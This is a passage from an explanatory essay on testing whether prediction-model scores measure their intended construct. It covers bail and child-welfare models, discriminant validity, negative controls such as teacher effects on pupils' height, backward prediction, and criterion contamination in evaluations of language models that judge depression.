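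Reliability is less obvious for a model's score. A fitted model always gives the same number for the same résumé, but it may give a different one for a slightly different résumé by the same person. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether similar inputs, possibly from different times, lead to similar outputs, and they warn that unreliable scores make validity harder to assess. They cite an experienced New York schoolteacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year. If many teachers' scores change this much from year to year, a single year's scores can't correlate strongly with anything else, even if the idea behind the measure is good.

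### A bail model and other crimes

Bail is a natural setting for this test because courts often record several outcomes for the same defendant, such as failure to appear at a hearing, a new arrest, and an arrest for a violent offence. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied about 758,000 defendants who faced a bail decision in New York City after arrests between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on that outcome. In their simulation, a court that followed the model's ranking could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

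Judges may have considered more than the risk of a missed hearing, whatever the law said. Suppose a judge jails a man who would certainly return to court but might attack his neighbour, and releases a harmless man who tends to forget appointments. Someone who counts only missed hearings will think the judge is bad at predicting. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem *omitted-payoff bias*. To see whether it explained their result, they checked the model against outcomes it had not been trained to predict.

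Judges released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. About 56% of those released failed to appear, compared with 15% of all released defendants. Police rearrested about 63% of them, compared with 26% of all released defendants, and arrested them for violent crimes more often than average. In the simulation, following the model's ranking reduced every category of crime, including violent crime.

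New arrests are less concentrated in the riskiest group than missed court dates, the outcome the model was trained to predict. People in that group were 3.7 times as likely as the average released defendant to miss court, and 2.4 times as likely to have a new arrest. This is still good evidence that a court could improve attendance without accepting more crime. But nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and new arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

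Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether pursuing one goal would harm another, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much why the same people miss court and get arrested. The reason matters a great deal if someone wants to call the score a measure of "dangerousness", because the score then has to predict arrests because it captures how dangerous people are.

### Child-welfare models and two unseen outcomes

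*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) reports a less favourable result for the proxy, from a study of Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. The county's screening tool predicts placement outside the home, but the call workers who use it want to know whether a child is at risk, and many at-risk children can stay with their families if they get help. The study examined whether a model focused on placement overlooks these children.

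De-Arteaga and colleagues used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk model, with more than 800 variables on the children and adults involved. They trained one model to predict placement within two years of the call and another to predict which calls the call workers would decide to investigate. They withheld two outcomes from all the models, as labels and as inputs. One was *substantiation*, meaning that the social worker who visited the home judged the allegation to be well founded. The other was whether the agency offered the family services after the investigation.

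These outcomes exist only for calls that the county investigated, so De-Arteaga and colleagues used *precision* instead of AUC. Precision here is the share of the highest-scoring investigated calls that had a given outcome. They regarded cut-offs between the top 25% and the top 35% as the most realistic, because the county can investigate about 40% of calls and workers choose many of those based on the call alone. They repeated the analysis ten times, training on three quarters of the data each time and testing on the rest.

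The placement model was much better at predicting placements, but the model of workers' decisions had substantially higher precision for both substantiation and services. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers respond to kinds of risk that the placement label misses. Both models used the same administrative records, so limits in the records cannot fully explain the placement model's lower precision for services.

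Placement can still be a reasonable label for some purposes, partly because it depends less on the habits of individual workers than milder outcomes do. A model that misses families who need some help may be acceptable if the construct is serious harm, but it fails if the construct is any risk that the agency could reduce. The workers' model may also have had an advantage, because the staff who substantiate allegations and offer services could share the call workers' ideas about which families are a concern.

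De-Arteaga and colleagues used the result to argue for a label that combines the call workers' decisions, wherever the workers are consistent with each other, with placement everywhere else. Only one worker handles each call, so they couldn't measure agreement directly and instead looked for calls where a model could predict the decision with at least 95% confidence. A confident prediction might still reflect the habits of one worker who takes most calls of a certain kind, such as those on the night shift. So they also estimated how much each prediction would change if a given worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and kept only the calls where no small group of workers dominated the prediction. A model trained on the combined label had considerably higher precision for substantiation and services than the placement model, and was about as good at finding placements.

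The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations based on emergency-room records, where they could define the true need for priority care. A model trained only on hospital admission had an AUC of about 0.80 for true need, and training on the combined label raised it to about 0.86 under several patterns of expert error. When every simulated expert turned away all women, the AUC of the combined-label model fell to 0.60. The real data have no record of true need, so a shared prejudice like this could go unnoticed.

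### What a pass supports

Even a score that predicts every outcome on the list may be measuring something other than the construct. Where public agencies use these models, it is probably most often general disadvantage. Poor people are more likely to have health problems, lose their homes and come into contact with the police, and Jacobs and Wallach observe that socioeconomic status is related to almost every social and economic construct.

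If missing court, a new arrest, eviction and an unpaid fine each correlated 0.5 with poverty and had nothing else in common, any two of them would correlate 0.25 with each other (0.5 times 0.5). A score that measured only poverty would correlate 0.5 with all four. Its correlation with new arrests would be twice that of a record of missed hearings, although it would contain no information about anyone's conduct beyond what poverty implies.

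Comparing the score with direct models would not reveal the problem. If the inputs carried information only about poverty, every model would rank people by poverty, whichever of the four labels it was trained on. All the rows of the grid would be identical, and each label would appear to be a perfect substitute for the others. Choosing very different reference outcomes normally makes a coincidence less likely, but it offers less protection here because poverty affects many different parts of life.

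A model trained to predict failure to appear could learn a lot about who owns a car and which courts are hard to reach. *Failures to Appear*, a page on a website about pretrial risk assessment, lists lack of transport, lack of childcare and the inability to miss work among the reasons people miss hearings. It quotes an Indiana judge who considers forgetting or being unable to come far more common than deliberate flight. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings* (2023), a study of defendants released before trial in four Arizona counties, found that the likelihood of missing court depended on the jurisdiction as well as on the defendant and the case.

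An analyst could repeat the test among people with similar incomes. In the invented example, the poverty score's correlations would all drop to zero. But income is a crude measure of disadvantage, and agencies often don't have it. The analyst could also test the score against an outcome that follows from poverty but has little to do with the construct, such as unpaid electricity bills for a bail model. If the score predicts unpaid bills about as well as it predicts missed hearings, its success at predicting new arrests is much weaker evidence that it measures the construct.

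## Discriminant validity: does the score track something it should not?

Checking only whether a bail score predicts successfully will not show whether it mostly reflects poverty. Campbell and Fiske made a similar point about psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), where they argued that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of other things. They also pointed out that a test result depends on both the trait and the method of measuring it, so an investigator needs at least two traits and two methods to separate their effects.

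### Two traits and two methods

The retail chain could try this with selling skill and punctuality. Managers rate each employee on both, and the shops also keep sales figures and clock-in times. Here are invented correlations among the four measures:

| | Selling (manager) | Punctuality (manager) | Selling (records) | Punctuality (records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, manager's rating | – | | | |
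| Punctuality, manager's rating | 0.55 | – | | |
| Selling, sales figures | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | |
| Punctuality, clock-in times | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.14 | – |

Managers' ratings correlate fairly well with the records for each trait, at 0.40 for selling and 0.54 for punctuality. When both the trait and the method differ, the correlations are only 0.09 and 0.10, so the traits look separate. But managers' ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.55, while the records for those traits correlate at 0.14. This is probably a halo effect, in which managers who like an employee rate that employee highly on everything.

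Campbell and Fiske wanted two measures of one trait to correlate more highly than measures of different traits, even different traits measured by the same method. The selling ratings fail this test because they correlate more strongly with the same managers' ratings of punctuality (0.55) than with how much the employees sell (0.40).

These figures come from a simple model in which true selling skill and true punctuality correlate at 0.2. That correlation accounts for 0.06 of the 0.55, and the managers' liking for certain employees accounts for the other 0.49.

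A prediction model trained on the selling ratings can also pick up the halo effect, if résumés contain anything that makes managers like people. It would then also predict punctuality ratings, and the chain might conclude that it had found a way to spot good all-round workers. Clock-in times would be a better check than punctuality ratings, because a manager's opinion doesn't affect them.

The full matrix is rarely practical for a prediction model. As Coston observes, it requires several measures of each construct, and people who evaluate an algorithm typically have only one measure of the thing it should not predict. The matrix is still a good reminder to find out who or what produced each record before drawing strong conclusions from a correlation.

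### Cut-offs

Some psychologists accept that two scales measure different things if their correlation, corrected for random error, is below 0.70. Others use 0.85 or 0.90. Suppose the selling ratings have a reliability of 0.74 and the punctuality ratings 0.85. Dividing their correlation of 0.55 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives 0.69, which is just below the 0.70 cutoff. If the chain had estimated the reliability of the selling ratings as 0.70, the result would have been 0.71, above the cutoff.

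Neither result would help the chain much. The chain wants to know whether its ratings are more closely related than the traits are, and since the traits correlate at 0.2, even 0.69 is far too high. A cut-off like 0.70 is meant for deciding whether two scales are similar enough to be treated as one.

In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Mikko Rönkkö and Eunseong Cho (2022) reviewed how researchers use the term. By their definition, two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. They treat this as a matter of degree. They suggest cutoffs for classifying problems by severity, for example treating a correlation credibly below 0.8 as no problem, but researchers must still judge what is "low enough" for the particular constructs.

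Coston similarly objects that comparing correlations across outcomes describes a pattern but provides no principled threshold for a violation. Ideally, someone who knows the field would set the threshold before anyone builds the model. Coston concedes this is often difficult and proposes a formal hypothesis test instead.

### Outcomes that should show nothing

Choosing a threshold is much easier when the expected association is zero. Epidemiologists look for such cases to test whether an apparent effect is real.

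Observational studies once suggested that flu vaccination roughly halved older people's risk of dying in winter. In *Evidence of Bias in Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Seniors* (2006), Lisa Jackson and colleagues checked this in the records of 72,527 people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people. Before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent, their risk was 61% lower. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and this could explain much of the difference during the season too.

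Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen (2010) set out the general method in *Negative Controls*. A *negative control outcome* is one that the treatment cannot affect but that shares the suspected source of bias. Hospital admissions for injury are another such outcome in studies of the flu vaccine. The vaccine doesn't prevent falls, but frail people fall more often and may also be less likely to get vaccinated.

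Both conditions matter. If the vaccine could prevent injuries, a link between vaccination and injuries would not be a sign of bias. And if the bias doesn't affect the control outcome, finding no link doesn't rule the bias out. For example, vaccinated people are no more likely than others to have been born in May, but they may still have been healthier to begin with.

The same reasoning applies to a prediction model, even though it has no treatment. If a score predicts outcomes because it reflects the construct, it should be unrelated to an outcome that the construct can't influence but a nuisance factor can. For a child-maltreatment risk score, cancer is one such outcome. Coston compares the outcome that an algorithm should not predict to a placebo or negative control, since strong performance on it would cast doubt on the model's validity.

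The analogy is imperfect, though, because a construct can be related to an outcome without influencing it. Heart disease does not cause grey hair, but a good score for heart disease will predict grey hair because both are more common in old age. An analyst who expects exactly zero association has to be sure that the construct and the control outcome have no such common cause, or compare people who are alike in that respect.

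### Who has a stroke on record

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, found signs of a nuisance factor in hospital data. They used emergency-department records to predict which patients would soon be diagnosed with stroke. Among the strongest predictors were an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as expected, but also accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis.

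All four of these end up in the records of people who go to the doctor. Many people with sinusitis, for example, just wait for it to pass, so it never enters their records. There could also be a medical reason for some of the four, since a fall can be an early symptom of a stroke and some patients stop taking blood thinners before a colonoscopy.

Strokes get into the records in a similar way. The patient has to notice symptoms and go to hospital, and a doctor has to order the right test and diagnose the stroke. Someone who has a mild stroke and stays at home is counted as not having had one. The model therefore predicts a mixture of having a stroke and getting medical attention, and a record of sinusitis helps predict the medical attention.

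Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors, because health data measure both outcomes and predictors imperfectly. If a hospital used this score to choose patients for brain scans, it would favour people who already see doctors often. People who rarely see doctors would get fewer scans, although the hospital is most likely to miss their strokes.

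This evidence concerns the model's inputs, and an odd predictor is sometimes a discovery. A discriminant test would check the score itself. The hospital could compare people with similar cardiovascular health and see whether those with higher stroke scores later have more colonoscopies and sinusitis diagnoses. If they do, stroke risk is unlikely to be the reason.

Another response is to look for a better label. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, discusses acute coronary syndrome, in which blocked arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. He separates the physiology from "a data question" about which recorded variable the model should predict. One candidate is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A troponin level depends less on a doctor's opinion than a diagnosis does, but a doctor still has to order the test, so patients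 whom nobody thought to test have no label.

### Teachers and their pupils' height

One negative control comes from education. A *value-added model* predicts each pupil's test score from last year's score and facts such as age and family income. Its estimate of the teacher's effect is the average difference between the pupils' actual and predicted scores. The construct is the teacher's effectiveness, and the proxy is the pupils' test scores.

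Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, ran such models on students' height, which teachers cannot plausibly affect. They had data on more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders in New York City's public schools between 2007 and 2010, whose height was measured every year by the city's fitness programme. The table gives the spread of the estimated teacher effects. An entry of 0.22 means that a teacher one standard deviation above average appears to raise students' results by 0.22 standard deviations.

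| Model | Height | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, grade 4 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Standard model, grade 5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Standard model with school differences removed, grade 4 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Children shuffled among teachers at random, grade 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Model that separates teachers from single classes, grade 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

According to the standard model, a fourth-grade teacher whose effect on height is one standard deviation higher adds about two-thirds of an inch to a student's height. In fifth grade, teachers seem to affect height as much as they affect English scores.

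Bitler and colleagues found little evidence that teachers' estimated effects on height arise because schools put certain kinds of children with certain teachers. About 65% of schools grouped fourth-graders into classes by their earlier maths results, but only about 10% appeared to group them by height, and chance would produce about 5%. Teachers whose pupils grew a lot one year also did not tend to have fast-growing pupils the next. The correlation between a fourth-grade teacher's estimated effects on height in successive years was zero or slightly negative, depending on the model, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for maths.

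They concluded that the height effects were almost certainly class-level noise. Some of this noise comes from which children happen to be in each class, but the random shuffling shows that this accounts for a spread of only about 0.06. The rest must come from something that affects a whole class in one year, such as an error in measuring that class's heights. Careless measurement in New York cannot fully explain the effects, because a similar pattern appeared in a national survey in which trained assessors measured the heights of younger children.

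A model can attribute this noise to teachers. Suppose a class's average result is *u* + *v*, where *u* is the teacher's lasting effect and *v* is the luck of that year's class. If *u* and *v* are unrelated, the variance of these averages across teachers is var(*u*) + var(*v*). A model with one year of data attributes all of this variance to the teachers. Pooling several years helps, but teachers in the New York data appeared in fewer than two years on average, so much of the luck remained.

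With at least two years of data, there is a way to separate the two. Luck changes from year to year and the teacher's lasting effect does not, so the covariance between a teacher's results in two different years is simply var(*u*). The model in the last row of the table uses this fact. The height effects disappear, as they should, while the maths effects shrink from 0.29 to 0.16 but remain. (Another way of fitting the same kind of model gives 0.20 for maths and still zero for height.)

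### What the height result implies for value-added models

Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* calls the height study's result fairly good news for value-added models that use several years of data, which researchers tend to prefer, and a warning about the single-year models that many school districts use. It rejects the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that the study proves value-added models are worthless.

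This seems right. The fault that the study exposed is closer to unreliability, and an ordinary discriminant test would have missed it. Teachers' effects on height were mostly unrelated to their effects on maths, so a teacher with a good maths score was not being rewarded for having tall pupils. The correlations were usually below 0.05 in size, though two were higher, at 0.20 and 0.09, and Bitler and colleagues could not explain them.

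The distinction matters little to a teacher who loses a job because of one unlucky class. By the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states with new teacher evaluation systems were using value-added models or similar measures of pupils' progress. Multi-year models are less noisy, but they take years to produce a result and aren't designed to detect recent improvement in a teacher. Districts that want to reward this year's effort are therefore drawn to single-year models, even though these are the models that showed teacher effects on pupils' height.

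The study is less informative about whether value-added scores are biased by some teachers getting better pupils. Since few schools group children by height, a test using height would probably show no problem even if grouping by ability badly distorted the maths scores. A negative control that shares this bias would be more useful, and Jesse Rothstein had found one in 2010. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect how much children learned in fourth grade, yet in several common models, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have "effects" on fourth-grade progress. Rothstein concluded that the models did not fully account for how schools assign pupils to teachers.

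Later researchers questioned how robust Rothstein's test was, and experimental evidence also counts against its result. When Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classes within Los Angeles schools, the usual value-added estimates predicted pupils' results with little bias. A larger project replicated the finding.

Evidence on long-term outcomes also supports the scores. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the school records of about a million children from a large urban district to tax records from early adulthood. One year with a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation higher raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3%. Pupils of these teachers were also less likely to have children as teenagers.

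Those figures come from comparing pupils with similar backgrounds and earlier test scores, so an unrecorded difference between the pupils could still explain them. Chetty and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened when teachers moved between schools. If a good fourth-grade teacher leaves, the next group of fourth-graders should do worse than the previous one. This method gave nearly the same estimate for college, 0.86 points, but its estimate for earnings was too imprecise to be informative.

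The study of teacher moves also had negative controls. A new teacher cannot change pupils' earlier test scores or their parents' characteristics, and neither was related to the changes in staff. College attendance changed for the cohort in which the teacher arrived or left, but not for earlier cohorts. These checks are more reassuring about the sorting of pupils than the height result is, because we would expect pupils' earlier scores to differ if better pupils had followed better teachers.

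The two studies are compatible. Chetty and colleagues used estimates from several years of classes and allowed a teacher's quality to drift over time. When Bitler and colleagues applied that kind of model to height, the teacher effects were 0.06 in fourth grade and 0.03 in fifth, no larger than chance would produce. A value-added score can contain real information about teaching and still be too noisy to use for decisions about one teacher's career.

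Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise pupils' lifetime earnings by $250,000 per classroom in present value. If a district has to identify the bottom 5% from three years of test scores, noise in the scores reduces the expected gain by about a quarter, to $185,000. Still, only 3.2% of the elementary maths teachers identified this way would really be better than the median.

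### Predicting the past

Besides other outcomes, a score can mistakenly track people's backgrounds, meaning facts that predate them or their own choices, such as place of birth or parents' education. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, propose checking a model against such facts. They call it *backward prediction* when a model relies on these facts, and *forward prediction* when it relies on things a person has some control over.

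Leaving background out of the inputs doesn't prevent backward prediction. A school's name on a résumé can reveal where an applicant grew up, and a flexible model will use that information. Hardt and Kim therefore examine the score rather than the list of inputs. Their *backward baselines* measure how much of a model's performance could come from background alone.

The simplest baseline is the best possible prediction from background alone. Suppose half of the retail chain's applicants grew up in towns and half in the country, and 70% of the town group and 30% of the country group would get good ratings from managers. Predicting a 0.5 chance of a good rating for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.7 for the town group and 0.3 for the country group reduces it to 0.21.

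Suppose the chain's model gives half of the town group a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.6, and gives half of the country group 0.4 and the other half 0.2. If these scores match the actual shares of good ratings, the model's error is 0.20. This is 0.05 lower than the error of the uninformed prediction, and background alone accounts for 0.04 of that improvement, or 80%. The model therefore mostly distinguishes town applicants from country applicants, though the chain may believe it assesses each applicant in detail.

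Hardt and Kim's other baseline replaces each score with the average score of people who have the same background. In the example, every score moves by 0.1, so the average squared change is 0.01. The model beats the prediction from background by the same amount (0.21 minus 0.20). Hardt and Kim prove that the two amounts always match if, within each background group, the scores are right on average and neither exaggerate nor understate the differences between people. This is a fairly weak form of calibration.

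This calculation is useful because an outside auditor can do it with only the scores and the background data, without access to the model's internals or to outcomes, which may be missing or unreliable. But someone still has to verify that the scores are calibrated, and that requires outcomes.

In the extreme case, which Hardt and Kim call a pure backward predictor, the score carries no information about the outcome beyond what background provides. Shuffling the scores among people with the same background would not make the predictions worse. Using such a score to choose individuals for help amounts to choosing a group by background and then picking people from it at random.

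Real models can come close to this. When Hardt and Kim used a national survey to predict people's medical spending over a year, a model with only background variables did nearly as well as models with every available variable. They think calling such a prediction an individual risk score is misleading, and they advise hesitating before basing policy on it.

They do not regard backward prediction as wrong in itself, and it doesn't show that a model has the wrong construct. People who grew up in towns may have had more chances to work in shops as teenagers and really be better at selling, or managers may just prefer people who sound like them. The model's reliance on background would be 80% in either case.

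### When some correlation is correct

To interpret that 80%, the chain would have to know how much better the town group really is at selling. The same difficulty arises whenever the construct a score is meant to measure is related to something the score should not track, as is the case for most constructs that public agencies and hospitals care about.

People who see a doctor frequently tend to be older and sicker, so they probably do have more strokes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 frequent patients have a stroke in a year, compared with 100 of 10,000 people who rarely see a doctor. If doctors record 90% of the strokes in the first group and 50% in the second, the records will show 180 strokes and 50 strokes. A model trained on those records will estimate that frequent patients have 3.6 times the risk of the other group, when the true figure is twice.

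A hospital that noticed this might try to remove every trace of doctor's visits from the score. Coston describes one method, adversarial training, which trains a model to predict its target well while predicting a sensitive attribute as badly as possible. If this worked perfectly here, the model would give the two groups the same average risk. That would also be wrong, and it would underrate older and sicker patients who need attention.

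The hospital could not find the correct ratio of 2 by collecting more records of the same kind. It would have to look for strokes in a way that doesn't depend on who seeks care, for example by examining a random sample of people from both groups. The chain could send mystery shoppers to a random sample of its staff to find out whether people from towns sell better. A few hundred careful observations might be enough to estimate the relation between the two constructs, even if they are far too few to train a model.

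Without such a sample, researchers may still be able to predict the direction of the correlation. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a health algorithm that used future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Only 18% of the patients it identified for extra care were Black. Because Black Americans' health is much worse on average, Jacobs and Wallach would have expected a measure of need to correlate with race in the opposite direction, and they treat the result as a threat to discriminant validity. The problem could be detected without knowing the exact correlation between race and medical need. Requiring the score to be unrelated to race would have been the wrong goal, because such a score would still have understated Black patients' needs.

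## Which reference outcomes make the tests informative

A bad proxy can correlate well with a bad reference outcome, and a near-zero correlation can also mislead if the reference outcome has little to do with the suspected problem. What the retail chain learns from either test therefore depends on which records it compares its ratings with. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A model with two factors

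Suppose that two things systematically affect a manager's rating. One is how well the employee works, which is the construct, *C*. The other is how much the employee benefits from favouritism toward the day shift, a nuisance factor, *N*. Everything else is noise, such as the manager's mood that week. The rating *P* and a reference outcome *R* are then

*P* = *aC* + *bN* + noise

*R* = *cC* + *dN* + noise

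*C*, *N*, *P* and *R* are standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are *loadings*. If the two factors are unrelated, a loading is the correlation between a record and a factor, and its square is the share of the record's variation that comes from that factor. If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, good work and favouritism each account for 36% of the variation in ratings, and noise accounts for the remaining 28%.

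The correlation between two standardised variables is the average of their product. Multiplying *P* by *R* gives nine terms. The averages of *C*² and *N*² are both 1. The other seven terms average 0, as long as the two factors are unrelated and the noise in each record is unrelated to everything else. That leaves

correlation = *ac* + *bd*.

The chain sees only this total. It can't see how much comes from good work (*ac*) and how much from favouritism (*bd*).

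Suppose a chain's ratings reflect good work and favouritism equally (*a* = *b* = 0.6), and the chain compares them with sales, which depend on good work and luck but not on favouritism (*c* = 0.8, *d* = 0). The correlation is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. Another chain's ratings reflect only favouritism and noise (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.8). It compares them with annual bonuses, which managers give partly for good work and partly to favourites (*c* = *d* = 0.6). The correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, which is also 0.48.

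The table gives the correlations for three kinds of ratings and four reference outcomes.

| Reference outcome | Good ratings (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0) | Half-good ratings (*a* = *b* = 0.6) | Worthless ratings (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (*c* = 0.8, *d* = 0) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Bonus (*c* = *d* = 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Hours on the day shift (*c* = 0, *d* = 0.7) | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
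| Height (*c* = 0, *d* = 0.05) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Bonuses are a misleading reference outcome here, because a chain that used them to choose between labels would reject the good ratings. Bonuses correlate equally with good and worthless ratings, and most strongly with half-good ratings, which mix work and favouritism in the same proportions as bonuses do.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's score, which has its own loadings. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves for linear regression that if the error in a proxy is correlated with the model's inputs, the model's prediction errors are also correlated with those inputs. If résumés revealed both good work and shift perfectly, a model trained on the half-good ratings would reproduce both parts and drop the noise. Its score would load 0.71 on each factor and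 correlate 0.57 with sales and 0.49 with day-shift hours. If résumés contained nothing about shifts, the score's loading on favouritism would be zero.

### What the reference outcome must depend on

In a predictive test, the chain wants to find out *a*, the loading of its ratings on good work. Rearranging the formula gives

*a* = (correlation − *bd*) / *c*.

The chain doesn't know *b*, so it can work out *a* only if *d* is zero. It also needs *c* to be well above zero, or even perfect ratings would show almost no correlation. A predictive reference outcome must therefore depend on the construct and not on the nuisance factor.

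A discriminant test is meant to find *b*, so its reference outcome must depend on the nuisance factor and not on the construct, as a negative control outcome does.

With sales as the reference, a correlation of 0.48 implies that *a* is 0.6. With bonuses, it implies only that *a* and *b* add up to 0.8. If neither is negative, *a* could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

The chain can set a lower limit on *a* even if it doesn't know how closely sales reflect good work. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, *a* must be at least 0.48, so good work accounts for at least 23% of the variation in ratings. Cronbach and Meehl set the lower limit for their creativity test in the same way, and called it tentative because *d*, in the notation used here, might not be zero.

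In practice *d* is rarely exactly zero, but it only needs to be small compared with the correlation. Because *b* cannot exceed 1, favouritism can contribute at most *d*. If *d* is 0.1 for sales, at least 0.38 of the 0.48 must come from good work. If *d* is 0.5, favouritism alone could produce the whole correlation. (Random error in the reference outcome lowers *c* and *d* together, so it weakens the correlation without changing the mixture.)

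Loadings can also be negative. Suppose most customers come in the evening, so day workers sell less than equally good night workers, and sales have loadings of *c* = 0.6 and *d* = −0.6. The half-good ratings would then have a correlation of 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 with sales, and the chain might discard them as pure noise. Cronbach and Meehl mention this exception to the rule that two tests of one construct should correlate. They add that an investigator can test the explanation only with an outside measure of one of the two attributes. The chain's shift records provide such a measure, so it could compare employees who work the same hours.

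The two factors may themselves be related, for example if better workers tend to get the day shift. If their correlation is *r*, the formula becomes

correlation = *ac* + *bd* + *r*(*ad* + *bc*).

With *r* = 0.3, good ratings would correlate at 0.17 with day-shift hours, and worthless ratings would correlate at 0.19 with sales. The chain would have to compare its results with these figures instead of with zero.

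### A pass that means nothing

Suppose the chain wants to show that its half-good ratings are free of favouritism. The ratings have a correlation of 0.42 with day-shift hours, which makes the problem obvious. But their correlation with height is only 0.03, so the chain could report discriminant validity if it checked them against height instead. Even ratings made of nothing but favouritism would correlate only 0.05 with height.

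For such cases, Coston uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard of *severe testing*. Passing a test makes a claim more credible only if the test would probably have detected a flaw had there been one.

With 200 employees and the usual 5% significance level, the chain would almost certainly detect the correlation of 0.42 with day-shift hours. It would detect the correlation of 0.03 with height about 7% of the time, hardly more than the 5% false-alarm rate it would have if there were no favouritism.

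More data would only partly help. The chain would need about 8,700 employees for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.03. Even then it could not interpret the result, because height might have a loading of 0.05 on good work instead of on favouritism (taller staff might reach the top shelves faster). Half-good ratings would produce the same correlation in either case. A weak tie to the construct matters less when a reference outcome is strongly tied to the nuisance factor, but height is only weakly tied to favouritism.

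One way to test whether a discriminant reference is sensitive enough is to build a deliberately bad score. The chain could score employees by shift alone and check how strongly that score correlates with height. If it barely does, then a weak correlation between height and the real model's score is no evidence in the model's favour.

### Criterion contamination

The formula also assumes that the noise in the ratings is unrelated to the noise in the reference outcome. Shared noise makes the ratings and the outcome correlate for a reason unrelated to either factor. Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*, which occurs when the outcome used to check a prediction comes partly from the same information as the prediction.

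Shared data are the most obvious source of spurious correlation between a proxy and a reference outcome. If the personnel software marks people as "top performers" based on their ratings, a model trained on ratings will predict that mark very well. Shared raters are harder to notice. Suppose a manager writes the ratings and sets the bonuses in the same week, and both have a loading of 0.5 on the manager's mood toward each employee. This adds 0.25 to the correlation between ratings and bonuses, even if neither is related to good work.

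Two records can also share a definition. For example, COMPAS and some other tools count a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures can give "a false sense of security".

PROBAST, a 2019 checklist that helps reviewers judge studies of clinical prediction models, covers some of these problems. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*, a systematic review, reproduces its questions, which include whether the definition of the outcome excludes the predictors and whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the checklist and also covers machine learning. When choosing a reference outcome, the same questions apply to the training label. A bonus that a manager sets without seeing the résumé can still be contaminated if the manager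 has just written the rating that serves as the label.

### Two interviews about depression

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of contamination directly. Several earlier studies had asked large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to estimate how depressed people were from what they said or wrote, and the estimates were often remarkably accurate. But in some of these studies, the models were given people's answers to the same depression questions that produced the score they had to predict.

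Studies using other kinds of text found weaker relations. In one, a model's predictions from people's Facebook posts correlated 0.37 with their answers to a depression scale. But these studies also used different people, models and measures of depression, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from contamination.

Li and colleagues therefore gave 110 people, mostly university students, two interviews in a row. A life-history interview covered school and work, relationships, sleep and eating, health, and plans for the future. A diagnostic interview then asked ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, and the number of symptoms a person reported was the main depression score. The participants had also filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

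The researchers gave three language models the transcript of one interview at a time and asked them to judge which symptoms the person had. Here are the correlations for one of them, GPT-4 Turbo:

| Transcript | Correlation with diagnostic-interview score | Correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interview | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life-history interview | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The model seems far better at predicting the diagnostic score when it reads the diagnostic interview, because the transcript contains the answers that determined the score. If an interviewer asks about trouble sleeping and the student says yes, the model only has to recognise the yes. Li and colleagues argue that the 0.90 measures reliability, because the model acts as a second scorer of the same interview. Human scorers agreed about as well, with a median agreement of 0.93 on individual questions.

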